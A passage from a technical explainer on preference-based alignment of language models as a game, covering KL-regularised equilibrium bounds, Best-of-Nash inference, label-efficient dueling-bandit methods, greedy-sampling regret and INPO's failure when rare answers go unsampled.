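The penalty limits that difference. By the identity for best responses in the regularised game, X = β KL(π̂, π̃). A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, gives KL(π̂, π̃) ≥ D²/2, so D is at most √(2X/β). Substituting,

X ≤ ε √(2X/β)

This inequality is called self-bounding because X appears on both sides. If X is small, the best rival must be close to π̂ and can therefore exploit very little of the error, which makes X smaller still. Dividing by √X and squaring gives X ≤ 2ε²/β, so the regularised gap is at most 4ε²/β.

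The constant in the squared limit grows as the penalty weight β shrinks. At ε = 0.01, the squared limit is 0.004 for β = 0.1 but 0.04 for β = 0.01, which is worse than the ordinary limit of 2ε = 0.02. The squared limit is smaller than the ordinary one only when ε is below β/2.

Lee and colleagues prove their theorem for a model in which each response has a known list of d features, φ(y), of length at most 1. The probability that y beats y' is the logistic function of φ(y)ᵀΘφ(y'), where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, so that opposite probabilities sum to one. If E is the error in the estimate of Θ, their bound with a KL penalty becomes

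exploitability(π̂) ≤ (1/4 + 1/(8β)) × average of ‖Eφ(y)‖² over responses y from π̂

The factor in front is 0.375 for β = 1, 1.5 for β = 0.1 and 12.75 for β = 0.01. The bound holds for any way of estimating Θ. A similar bound holds for every strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. Earlier proofs of fast rates relied on the exact exponential formula for the best response under KL.

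The average in this bound runs only over the learned policy's own responses, but the data must still be informative about rivals, because ‖Eφ(y)‖ is the largest error that y's score could have against *any* rival feature vector of length 1. Under this model, the data need to cover only d directions of feature space instead of every possible text. Lee and colleagues assume a policy that supplies such data, and use the theorem to bound regret when a learner keeps collecting comparisons.

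Estimation errors usually shrink like 1/√n, so under the squared bound the regularised gap shrinks like 1/n. Lee and colleagues also describe a separate 2026 result for KL-penalised games, in which the plug-in equilibrium achieves a fast rate from fixed data without pessimism. This suggests that, with enough coverage, the penalty may largely replace pessimism.

A developer who cares about plain win rates gains much less. For a uniform reference over K responses, the original gap can exceed the regularised gap by up to 2β log K. The original gap is therefore at most 4ε²/β + 2β log K, which is about 5.7 ε √(log K) for the best choice of β. This bound is again proportional to ε, and for three or more responses it is worse than the 2ε bound from solving the original game directly.

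### Solving the game when the question arrives

A developer can also leave the language model's weights unchanged and use the learned preferences only when a user sends a prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* proposes Best-of-Nash, which samples N responses from the reference model, compares every pair using the preference model, finds the Nash policy of the resulting N-by-N game by linear programming, and samples the answer from that policy. With N = 64, this takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

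The paper proves that the true gap is at most 3 ε_avg C, where C is now the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, provided that N is at least 4 log(2/ε_avg) × C. Because the rival may give responses that the sample missed, the proof replaces it with an imitation that picks only from the sampled responses. The imitation accepts each response with a probability that depends on how much more often the rival gives it than the reference model does. When N is large enough, the imitation closely matches the rival and adds at most ε_avg² C to the gap. Errors in the preference model add at most 2 ε_avg C, by the same reweighting as before.

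A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces linear programming with repeated updates on the sampled responses. In each round, it measures win rates against the current mixture and uses them both to update a running policy and to anticipate the next round. It returns the average over rounds, which has a duality gap of at most 5 ε_avg C.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* also proves that no method can remove the factor C. Suppose there are K equally likely responses, and the preference model slightly favours the first over all the others. In truth, the first response might beat the second by more than the model indicates, or the second might narrowly beat the first. The model's output is the same in both cases, so any method must hedge between the two responses. The error affects only one pair out of many, so it barely raises the average error ε_avg. The resulting lower bound is ε_avg C/(2√2),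 and the upper bound for Best-of-Nash is about 8.5 times as large.

According to the paper, the best achievable loss with rewards grows only with the square root of coverage, and the only coverage that matters is that of the policy one wants to match.

C is easy to compute. The coefficient C(π) = Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y) is convex in π, so it is largest for a policy that always gives a single response, where it equals 1/π_ref(y). The worst such response is the one that the reference model gives least often. Hence

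C = 1 / (smallest reference probability)

For K equally likely responses, C equals K. With three responses and ε_avg = 0.05, the theorem requires 45 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.45, which is weak even for so few responses. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_avg is below 1/(3C). For the 400-token answer used earlier, with a probability of one half per token, C is at least 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. No preference model is accurate enough to make the bound informative in that case, and nobody can draw the required number of samples.

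A guarantee against a limited set of rivals is more realistic. Suppose that both the learned policy and its rivals must have coverage coefficients of at most M. Then, by the reweighting argument, the equilibrium of the estimated game within that set has a gap of at most 2 ε_avg M against rivals in the set. A policy that picks the best of ten reference samples by a fixed ranking has a coefficient of at most 10, so M = 10 includes it. With ε_avg = 0.01, no rival in the set would win more than 60% of comparisons against the learned policy. The guarantee doesn't cover a rival that always returns one particular long text, but this omission often matters little.

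The experiments in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* used 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a preference model of the same size. At ε_avg = 0.05, the theorem would cover 64 samples only if C were at most about 4. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the chosen answers with reference answers from the datasets TLDR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (following instructions). It judged each pair in both orders, and if the two judgments disagreed, the pair counted as a draw, worth half a win.

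| Method | TLDR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

Each dataset supplied 100 prompts, so every figure has a standard error of up to five points. The differences between the two methods are small enough to be noise. The gains of 23 to 25 points on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback are much larger than the noise, but the gain on TLDR is less certain. On TLDR, both methods also matched a DPO-trained version of the same model, and a preference model one-twentieth the size worked about as well.

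These results are good evidence that choosing among 64 samples with a preference model improves answers. They are weaker evidence for choosing by equilibrium, since the table doesn't compare it with any other way of choosing from the same samples. Each win rate is measured against one fixed opponent, the dataset's own answer, so it doesn't bound the duality gap.

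## Which comparisons matter when there are only a few candidate responses?

A fixed dataset can lack the comparison that determines the outcome of the game. A developer who chooses which pairs to label can include that comparison and skip pairs that don't affect the outcome. The simplest case is a single prompt with d candidate responses, no KL penalty, and rivals limited to the same candidates. Each label records which of two responses a judge preferred on one occasion. If people prefer y to y' 60% of the time, 40% of the labels point the other way, so measuring the preference takes many labels.

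The number of labels needed depends on the developer's goal. Learning the whole preference table requires estimating a probability for each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs. Finding a policy with a small gap can take far fewer labels, because large parts of the table may have no effect on the gap. A developer who already has a policy may only want to certify it, which means putting a reliable upper limit on its gap.

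### Certifying takes one average per candidate

A policy's strongest rival can always be a single response, so a developer can certify a policy π by estimating each candidate's win rate against it. For each candidate, the developer repeatedly draws an opponent from π and counts how often the candidate wins. The developer doesn't need separate win rates against each opponent, so certifying π with d candidates takes only d averages instead of the about d²/2 probabilities in the full table of pairwise preferences.

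Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of labels. The average of m independent labels is off by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2mt²). So for k averages to all be within t of the truth with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to collect

m = log(2k/δ) / (2t²)

labels for each. With 50 candidates, an accuracy of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Task | Quantities to estimate | Labels for each | Total |
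|---|---|---|---|
| Certify one policy | 50 | 1,521 | 76,050 |
| Estimate every pair | 1,225 | 2,160 | 2,646,000 |

An accuracy of 0.05 in the win rates means 0.05 in exploitability and 0.1 in the duality gap.

The certificate covers only one policy, which the developer must choose before collecting the labels. Otherwise the policy may look good only because it fits the noise in those labels. The full table covers every policy, but it needs about as many labels as 35 separate certificates.

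Certification is close to a standard problem in statistics. Each candidate is like a slot machine that pays out when it beats π, and the developer wants to know how good the best machine is. *Sample Complexity of Identifying the Nonredundancy of Nontransitive Games in Dueling Bandits* (2025) cites Mannor and Tsitsiklis's proof that finding a machine within ε of the best of n takes at least order (n/ε²) log(1/δ) plays in the worst case. The figure of 76,000 therefore probably can't be improved much when many candidates are close to the best.

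Collecting 76,000 human labels for one prompt is impractical. A preference model that outputs a probability gives the entry for a pair in one call, without sampling noise, so 1,225 calls fill the whole table. Choosing pairs carefully therefore matters most when the labels are noisy.

### Finding a policy without learning the table

The simplest way to find a policy is to label random pairs, estimate the table, and solve the estimated game. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, prove that this method reaches an exploitability of ε with order d²/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove a matching lower bound only for settings where people judge responses on two or more criteria.

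But sampling pairs at random can need this many labels with ordinary preferences too. Suppose two of 50 candidates always beat the other 48, and one of the two beats the other 55% of the time. Only the comparison between these two is difficult. About 600 labels are enough to tell which is better with 95% confidence, but random sampling picks that pair on average once in 1,225 labels, so it needs about 735,000. A developer who dropped the other 48 candidates after a few losses each would save nearly all of those labels.

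Random sampling does much better when the equilibrium is spread over many responses. Bhatia and colleagues study a version of rock-paper-scissors with an odd number d of responses, each of which beats half of the others 75% of the time and loses to the other half just as often. The Nash policy plays all d responses equally, so a response's win rate against it is an average of d table entries, whose errors partly cancel. With 51 responses, the error in this average is about a seventh of the error in a single entry. As a result, order d/ε² labels are enough. This rate applies only once the number of labels passes a threshold that depends on the game, and the proof assumes a unique equilibrium that uses every candidate.

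A developer can get the same d/ε² rate on any game by letting the results decide which pairs to compare. In the approach known as *sparring*, two learning algorithms play against each other:

1. Each learner keeps a probability for every candidate and draws one response.
2. A judge compares the two responses. Each learner finds out only whether its own response won.
3. Each learner divides this result by the probability of having drawn that response, to make up for the rounds in which it drew something else. It then applies a multiplicative-weights update.

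Algorithms that learn only from the option they tried are called *bandit* algorithms. The earlier link between regret and the duality gap also holds for two learners. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues, 2023) shows that the duality gap of their average policies is at most the sum of their average regrets. In a preference game, the developer can pool the two averages into one policy, and the same limit applies to its duality gap. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) notes that with a bandit algorithm called Exp3-IX, the average play reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium after about 2d/ε² comparisons, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 50 candidates and ε = 0.05, that would be 40,000 comparisons, but the missing factors could make the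 real number many times larger.

So in the worst case, finding a good policy takes as many labels as certifying one, up to those factors. Sparring achieves this because losing responses soon become rare on both sides, so it almost never compares two bad responses.

The guarantee covers the average policy, as in self-play with known preferences. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves better regret bounds for games whose equilibria use few responses. When a single response is an equilibrium, the last policy also converges.

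### Adding a response that always loses

The A/B/C example shows which comparisons an efficient learner can skip. Add a response D that loses to all three others. It beats A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Nash policy still plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and never plays D. Against this policy, D wins

(1 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3) / 7 = 25.7%

of the time. To leave D out, the developer needs to know only that this figure is below 50%. Suppose the developer knows some of D's results and assumes that D would win every comparison that nobody has labelled:

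| Pairs without labels | D's highest possible win rate |
|---|---|
| D and A | 34% |
| D and C | 46% |
| D and A, D and C | 54% |
| D and B | 71% |

The comparison with B is essential, because the Nash policy plays B more than half the time. The developer can skip the comparison with A. The estimates for B and C can then both be off by up to 0.18 without changing the conclusion.

If an exploitability of 0.05 is acceptable, the 54% in the third row is low enough for the developer to skip both A and C, but doing so would take more labels than it saves. D's win rate against B would then have to be at most 21.25%, and it takes nearly 10,000 labels to tell that apart from 20% with 95% confidence.

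It is simpler to draw D's opponents from the Nash policy itself, which splits the labels between the pairs in the right proportions. To certify with 95% confidence that no response wins more than 55%, allow a 1.25% chance of error for each of the four. D then needs only about 26 labels, because its true win rate is 29 points below the limit. A, B and C tie with the Nash policy, so they are only 5 points below the limit and need 877 draws each. (A third of those draws match a response with itself and need no label.)

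The same reasoning applies to every pair. Suppose the estimate of P(y ≻ y') is too high by e. The error raises the estimated win rate of y against the policy π by π(y')e, and lowers that of y' by π(y)e. It has no effect if π gives neither response any probability. If a fifth response E also lost to A, B and C, the developer would never need to compare D with E. An error also does little harm if it affects only a response that loses to the policy by a wide margin. Labelling is therefore most useful for pairs that match likely equilibrium responses with their strongest challengers.

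This rule saves the most comparisons when the equilibrium uses few responses. Dudík and colleagues sampled over a million preference tables from a web-search dataset, and no equilibrium in them used more than five options. With 50 candidates and five in the equilibrium, only 235 of the 1,225 pairs include an equilibrium response. Search rankings aren't model responses, but the earlier finding that one of 64 sampled responses usually beats all the rest also suggests that equilibria use few responses.

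A user study by Bhatia and colleagues illustrates the benefit of choosing comparisons carefully when labels are few. They asked 50 people to compare five driving styles for a simulated car, covering all ten pairs, and one style was the equilibrium by itself. With 50 labels per pair, Hoeffding's inequality puts all ten estimates within 0.24 of the truth at 95% confidence. Dividing the same 500 labels evenly among the winning style's four pairs would have narrowed this to 0.14 for those pairs. The researchers couldn't have known at the start which four pairs to choose, but could have moved labels towards them as results came in.

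### How much can a learner save in general?

*Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (2023) proves that if a response scores Δ less than the value of the game against the Nash policy, ruling it out takes about 1/Δ² samples, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that depends on the required confidence. For D, Δ is 0.243, so 1/Δ² is about 17 before the logarithmic factor.

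The theorem covers only games in which one player has two options, so it doesn't apply to a preference game with three or more responses. *Open Problem* (Maiti, 2025) lists the best possible bound of this kind for larger games as unknown. *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization with Noisy Feedback* (Jiang) gives an algorithm for games of any size. When both players have d options, it needs on the order of d²/ε samples, multiplied by constants that depend on the game. This scales better with ε than sparring's d/ε² but worse with d, so even if the constants are small, the algorithm needs fewer samples than sparring only when ε is below about 1/d, or 0.02 for 50 candidates.

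Researchers know more about the case in which one response, the *Condorcet winner*, beats all the others. Maiti and colleagues prove that a learner can identify it with about

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/Δᵢ²

labels, where Δᵢ is the winner's margin over response i and the sum runs over all the other responses. Their algorithm works in rounds. In preference terms, it looks for a candidate against which the others typically do badly, compares all the others with that one, and drops the half that do worst. In their experiments, this did much better than pairs of bandit learners.

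Maiti and colleagues present the rate as optimal up to logarithmic factors, but Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, show that a learner can sometimes do far better. Take three responses R, S and W:

- W beats R 50.1% of the time
- W beats S 90% of the time
- S beats R 90% of the time

The sum above is about a million, almost all of it from W's tiny margin over R. But if the developer knows that one response beats all the others, S beating R rules out R, and W beating S rules out S. About 12 labels for each of these two pairs are enough to identify W with 95% confidence, without comparing W and R. The older rate is guaranteed to be optimal if the winner is also every other response's strongest opponent, but here R's strongest opponent is S.

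A learner doesn't know in advance which opponent will show that a response is weak. According to Saad and colleagues, if s of the K candidates beat a response by at least Δ, finding one of them takes about K/(sΔ²) labels. Confirming the loss then takes another log(1/δ)/Δ². Suppose that one of 50 candidates beats the other 49 by 0.05, and each of those loses to 24 of the others by 0.4. Using the winner's margins to rule out the other 49 takes about 19,600 labels, but finding opponents that beat them by 0.4 takes about 640. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

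If only one candidate beats a response by a wide margin, the learner may also have to try nearly every candidate to find it. The learner therefore can't follow the rule about strong challengers from the start, and has to collect some labels for every candidate first.

### When near-ties make the equilibrium unstable

The rule also assumes that a learner can work out which responses the equilibrium is likely to use. With R, S and W, W beats R 50.1% of the time, and the Nash policy always plays W. If R instead beat W 50.1% of the time, the preferences would form a cycle, and the Nash policy would play W and R 49.9% of the time each and S 0.1%. Changing one table entry by 0.2 percentage points would therefore move about half of the probability from W to R.

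Finding out which case is true with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million labels. A learner trying to settle the equilibrium's weights would use nearly all its labels on this one pair. Yet always playing W is almost equally good in both cases. If R beats W, this policy has an exploitability of 0.001 and a duality gap of 0.002. Bhatia and colleagues describe a general pattern in which a small change in the table can move the equilibrium a long way but hardly changes the old equilibrium's worst-case result.

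Finding exact equilibrium weights can take many queries even when there is no noise. Hadiji and colleagues consider a learner that, in each query, proposes a policy for each side and sees exactly how every response would do against each policy. In some games with K options per player, the learner needs at least K/2 − 1 queries to find an exact equilibrium, while K queries are enough to read the entire table. An ε-approximate equilibrium takes only on the order of log(K)/ε queries.

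The learner should therefore use the gap to decide when to stop. It can choose any policy that looks good and test every candidate against it with fresh labels. Candidates that clearly lose drop out early, as D did. If some candidate wins too often, the learner changes the policy to counter that candidate and tests again. Each new test is allowed a smaller chance of error, so that the total stays within 5%. In the R/S/W example, always playing W can pass a 55% limit after roughly a thousand labels, although the developer still wouldn't know whether W or R wins their direct comparison.

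## Is it enough to compare the current policy's own responses?

A learner can try every response when there are only 50 candidates. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so developers usually generate responses from the current model, collect preference labels on them, retrain, and repeat with the new model. In theory this works well when the penalty for leaving the reference model is strong. When the penalty is weak, the model may almost never produce the response that would beat it, and the labels then contain no information about that response.

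### Learning while the labels arrive

In the online setting, each round starts with a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner picks two responses, and a judge labels the preferred one. The learner can use all earlier labels to pick the next pair. Regret here means best-response regret in the regularised game, counted only for the policy that supplies the first response.

Greedy sampling is the simplest strategy for this setting. In each round, the learner does the following:

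1. Fit the preference model to all the labels so far, by choosing the candidate model that makes them most likely.
2. Find the equilibrium of the regularised game that this model defines.
3. Draw one response from the equilibrium policy and the other from a chosen opponent, then ask for a label.

"Greedy" here means that the learner uses its current estimate as it is, without adding a bonus for responses whose estimates are uncertain. The policy is still random because the equilibrium of the regularised game is random.

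Papers differ in the opponent they use. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the Wu and colleagues who developed SPPO) proposed an algorithm for general preferences that draws the opponent's response from the reference model. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) analyses the same algorithm. Lee and colleagues use a separate policy, fixed in advance, whose responses are varied enough to cover the whole feature space. Of these methods, only Kang's and INPO, the self-play method described earlier, draw every response they compare from the current policy.

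### Why a greedy learner doesn't get stuck at once

Greedy choice, which means always picking the option with the best average so far, is usually a bad way to learn. Suppose a gambler tries two slot machines once each, wins on the worse one and loses on the better one. A greedy gambler never goes back to the better machine, because its average payout stays at zero while the other's stays above zero.

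The KL penalty rules out such complete neglect. As shown earlier, it keeps any response from becoming more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model, however wrong the estimated preferences are. Wu and colleagues point out that the same factor limits how rare a response can become, because the normalising constant in the equilibrium formula is at most e^(1/β). Every policy the learner could compute therefore satisfies

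e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ e^(1/β)

In the A/B/C example with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, suppose a few misleading labels lead the learner to estimate that A loses every comparison with B and C, which tie with each other. The estimated equilibrium still gives A about once in 298 answers. If both responses come from the current policy, A appears in about one pair in 149. If the opponent's response comes from the reference model, A appears in at least a third of the pairs, and the new labels soon reveal the mistake. At β = 0.01, the current policy would give A less than once in 10²¹ answers, so only responses from the reference model could reveal the error.

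The upper limit helps too, because a best-response policy in the regularised game also keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference model's. A response that the reference model rarely gives therefore has only a limited effect on the duality gap, so the data still cover the responses that matter. This coverage holds only up to factors like e^(1/β), which appear in the regret bounds.

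### From shrinking errors to logarithmic regret

Wang and colleagues assume that the true preference function is one of N candidates. Their bound combines three facts:

- The estimate improves steadily. With probability 1 − δ, its expected squared errors on the kinds of pairs already sampled, summed over all past rounds, stay below a constant times log(NT/δ), where T is the number of rounds. After t rounds, the average squared error is therefore of order 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors.
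- Old data stay relevant. Any two policies in the run are within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other, since both are within e^(1/β) of the reference model. The squared error on the current policy's responses is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the average over past rounds.
- The penalty makes small errors matter less, as shown earlier. Here, exploitability is at most (2/β)e^(1/β) times the average squared error on pairs that match the current policy with the reference model.

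Multiplying these together gives an exploitability that falls like 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T, the total regret is at most of order

(1/β) × e^(3/β) × log T × log(NT/δ)

If exploitability depended on the error itself instead of its square, it would fall only like 1/√t, and the total would grow like √T.

Wu and colleagues had already proved a logarithmic bound, but theirs also contains the eluder dimension, D. To calculate D, take each new pair of responses and find the largest possible ratio of two candidate functions' disagreement on that pair to their disagreement on all past pairs. D is the sum of the squares of these ratios, each capped at 1, for the sequence of pairs that makes the sum largest. If each pair has its own unrelated probability, past pairs don't help predict a new one, so 64 responses to one prompt, which form about 2,000 pairs, give a D of at least about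 2,000. D is much smaller if the candidate functions generalise well from one pair to another. Wang and colleagues' bound does not contain D, although log N still grows with the number of candidates.

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling in simulations with six responses and β = 1. Its regret was slightly higher than that of methods that select stronger opponents. This is an easy case, since at β = 1 no response can become more than 2.7 times rarer than it is under the reference model.

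Even at β = 1, a method with the better rate can need more data because of its constants. Wu and colleagues give explicit constants for a version that learns from a fixed dataset. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, it needs about 32 million comparisons to guarantee a duality gap of 0.1, even if the data cover the reference model perfectly. The pessimistic algorithm of Ye and colleagues, whose error shrinks only like 1/√n, needs about 215,000 in its own best case. This comparison is rough because the two coverage conditions differ, but on these figures the method with the faster rate needs fewer comparisons only for gaps below about 0.0007.

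### Removing the exponential by assumption

Lee and colleagues obtain a bound with no exponential factor. They use the model described earlier, in which each response has d known features and an unknown matrix determines the preferences. Their opponent policy has to cover every direction of the feature space. More precisely, for every direction, the average squared component of its responses' features must be at least C_min. The regret of greedy sampling is then at most of order

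(d⁴ / (β C_min)) × (log T)²  or  d² × √(T / C_min),

whichever is smaller, ignoring some logarithmic factors and a constant that grows when preferences are very lopsided. The second form doesn't depend on β, so the guarantee survives as the penalty disappears.

The exponential disappears because the opponent always supplies comparisons in every direction, however far the current policy has drifted. The difficulty is now choosing an opponent that does this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they assume such coverage to separate the effect of the penalty from the problem of exploration. They suggest that developers may approximate it by sampling from several models or at several temperatures. Such sampling plausibly adds variety, but that doesn't guarantee that any particular direction has enough weight.

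The bound also grows quickly with the number of features, d. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so C_min is at most 1/d, and the logarithmic form is at least of order d⁵/β. With 1,000 features, d⁵ is 10¹⁵. For such cases, Lee and colleagues analyse a strategy in which the learner draws both responses from the coverage policy for an initial period, then commits to the resulting equilibrium. If the preference matrix has rank 2r, the regret is of order √(rT/β) / C_min². This regret grows faster with T but more slowly with d, so the strategy can be the better choice when labels are scarce.

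### Regret that stops growing

Kang proves a bound that doesn't grow with T, even though every response comes from the current policy. The difference comes mostly from how regret is defined. The learner fits a Bradley–Terry reward and collects data with the usual random policy, but Kang measures its "temperature-zero regret", which is the reward it would lose in each round by giving only the response with the highest fitted reward.

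The theorem again assumes that, under every candidate reward function, one response beats all others by a fixed margin. A fitted reward that ranks the wrong response first must then differ noticeably from the true reward, and the probability that such a reward still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of labels. For example, if the expected regret per round starts at 1 and halves every 100 rounds, the total never exceeds about 145. The random policy's regret can still grow like log T. In Kang's simulation, the temperature-zero policy's total regret levels off while data collection remains random.

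As before, this helps only when a top response exists. Even then, a bound that doesn't depend on T can be very large. The proof uses the same kind of limit on how far a policy can move from the reference model, and the theorem gives no numerical value for the total.

### A response that INPO never sees

Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can fail for a very long time when β is small. Their example has one prompt and three responses, which we can call the usual answer, the better answer and the worse answer:

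- the better answer always beats the usual one
- the usual answer always beats the worse one
- the better and worse answers tie

No Bradley–Terry reward is consistent with the tie between the better and worse answers, since the better answer would then also beat the worse one. The reference model gives the better and worse answers with probability e^(−1/(4β)) each, and otherwise gives the usual answer.

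INPO starts at the reference model, so in nearly every pair it samples, both responses are the usual answer. The terms for the two responses then cancel in INPO's loss, so every policy fits these pairs equally well and they give no signal for updating the policy. If the policy stays at the reference model, the next round draws from the same distribution and has the same problem.

A run with n pairs in each of T + 1 rounds draws 2n(T + 1) responses, and each is one of the two rare responses with probability 2e^(−1/(4β)). The probability of drawing at least one rare response is therefore at most 4n(T + 1)e^(−1/(4β)). So if the total number of labels, n(T + 1), is below δe^(1/(4β)) / 4, INPO remains stuck with probability at least 1 − δ.

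| β | Frequency of the better answer | Labels with at least a 50% chance of still being stuck | Average labels until a rare answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 148 | 18 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 72 billion | 9 billion | 18 billion |

The obstacle is trivial at β = 0.05 but insurmountable at β = 0.01. The loss from being stuck is large in both cases, since the reference model's regularised gap is 0.49 at β = 0.05 and 0.50 at β = 0.01. In plain comparisons, the better answer beats the reference model 99.3% of the time. The regularised equilibrium at β = 0.05 gives the better answer about 77% of the time, the usual one 9% and the worse one 14%.

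Nan and colleagues call this gap constant because it doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows. Their proof guarantees a smaller amount, 2β KL(π_ref, π*), which is 0.24 at β = 0.05 and 0.09 at β = 0.01. In the proof, the algorithm also chooses the reference model when all policies fit equally well, and a luckier choice would avoid the gap. But this tie-break is reasonable for a model trained by gradient descent, because a pair of identical responses produces no gradient and leaves the weights unchanged.

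INPO fails only because its own responses don't include the necessary comparison. Limited models and poor optimisation are not the cause. The class of allowed policies contains the equilibrium and the exact updates that lead towards it.

### Strong and weak penalties

This result is consistent with logarithmic regret, because the regret bounds describe growth in T for a fixed β, and their constants may grow exponentially as β shrinks. On the same three answers, greedy sampling with a reference-model opponent could have the same problem. Suppose one candidate preference function wrongly predicts that the usual answer always wins. It fits the data as well as the true function does until the better answer appears, and a learner that happens to choose this candidate will avoid the better answer. The error then goes undetected until the reference model samples the better answer, which takes about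 e^(1/(4β)) rounds on average. At β = 0.01, regret would rise by about 0.25 per round for some 72 billion rounds before leveling off.

A learner that explores deliberately would try the better answer much sooner because it has no data on that answer. Wang and colleagues analyse such a learner, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimates. They prove a regret bound of order D/β or √(DT), whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows how the constants in the bounds depend on β. The entry for Wu and colleagues gives the full dependence, which their headline bound leaves out and which Wang and colleagues extracted from Wu and colleagues' proof.

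| Bound | Also multiplied by | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | D | 8,100 | 10⁴² | 10³⁹⁷ |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues, without D | log T | 20 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³² |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues, with D | D | 2.7 | 220,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| With an uncertainty bonus | D | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when e^(3/β) log T is smaller than D. For 100,000 rounds, D must exceed about 230 at β = 1 and about 10¹⁴ at β = 0.1. So with a strong penalty and a rich class of preference functions, the reference model's randomness provides enough exploration, and the learner can skip the computationally intensive step of calculating uncertainty bonuses. With a weak penalty, explicit exploration has a much better guarantee.

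These are upper bounds, and those for greedy sampling may be far too pessimistic. The three-answer example shows that an exponential factor can occur, but its exponent is only 1/(4β), compared with 1/β or more in the bounds. Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with three prompts, three responses and rewards observed directly. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, while the learner with uncertainty bonuses did better when the penalty was weak enough. The simulation supports the direction of the trade-off, but its small size and easy feedback mean it can't show where the crossover lies for a language model.

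A simple calculation gives a better sense of scale. Take G from the earlier example, the response that always beats all the others. The regularised equilibrium multiplies its odds by e^(1/(2β)), so it gives G at least half the time if the reference model gives it at least this often:

| β | Required frequency of G under the reference model |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 149 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

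If a developer labels 100,000 pairs drawn from the reference model, the labels cover 200,000 responses. At β = 0.05, any G common enough to dominate the equilibrium would appear among them about nine times or more. At β = 0.01, G could dominate the equilibrium and still be far too rare to appear even once. The threshold for this number of labels is a β of about 0.04, where a G just common enough to dominate would appear about once. Nan and colleagues make the better answer common enough to dominate the equilibrium yet rare enough for INPO to miss, which is possible only when β is small.

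As G showed earlier, though, a strong penalty can leave the equilibrium easy to beat in plain comparisons. Greedy sampling therefore has its best guarantees in the games where the equilibrium is least informative about plain win rates.

### Is a real model like the worst case?

Developers do use very weak penalties. Nan and colleagues ran INPO with β = 0.0025 in their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With this β, INPO could collect about 3 × 10⁴² labels on the three-answer example and still have an even chance of learning nothing. Yet INPO improved the Llama model, raising its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.6% to 45.8% over three rounds of training.

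One reason is that the example makes the better answer rarer as β falls. In practice, the reference model determines how often a good answer appears, and lowering β doesn't change that. If the better answer has probability 1 in 1,000, INPO will draw it after roughly 1,000 responses at any β. Missing a rarer answer matters more when β is smaller, because the equilibrium then puts more probability on answers that the reference model seldom gives.

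Another reason is that the example has only one prompt, and its responses are unrelated. Almost any particular long text is rarer than one in 10⁴³, but a language model can learn from many answers of the same kind, such as answers that include an arithmetic check. Improvements on some prompts can also carry over to others. The relevant figure is the probability of producing any answer of that kind, which may be quite high even when each wording is extremely rare.

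The improvement is weaker evidence about the duality gap. The labels in that experiment came from a reward model, so the training preferences contained no cycles, and AlpacaEval uses one fixed opponent. INPO could have raised the model's win rate by making it give the better of its ordinary answers more often, without finding answers it rarely produced.

The number of responses sampled in training gives a rough idea of how rare an answer it could have found. INPO drew eight responses for each of 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, or 480,000 in total. If the model gives a kind of answer once in 1,000 responses, and training doesn't change that frequency, the answer will appear about 480 times. At a constant frequency of once in ten million, there is about a 95% chance that it will never appear. An answer that never appeared could beat the final model on every prompt, and the run's labels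 wouldn't show it.

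## How can the gap of a trained language model be estimated?

The duality gap depends on the best of all possible rivals, and nobody can try every text that a language model could write. A developer can only test particular rivals. If a rival r beats the policy π with probability P(r ≻ π), the best rival does at least as well, so

gap(π) ≥ 2 P(r ≻ π) − 1

A rival that wins 60% of comparisons shows that the gap is at least 0.2. A rival that wins less than half doesn't improve the lower bound, since a copy of π already wins half the time. For a short fixed list of candidate responses, a developer can also compute an upper bound on the gap, as described earlier. For open-ended text, testing rivals gives only lower bounds, and the tests differ in the resources they require and in how thorough the search for a strong rival is.

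### Comparing the policy with existing models

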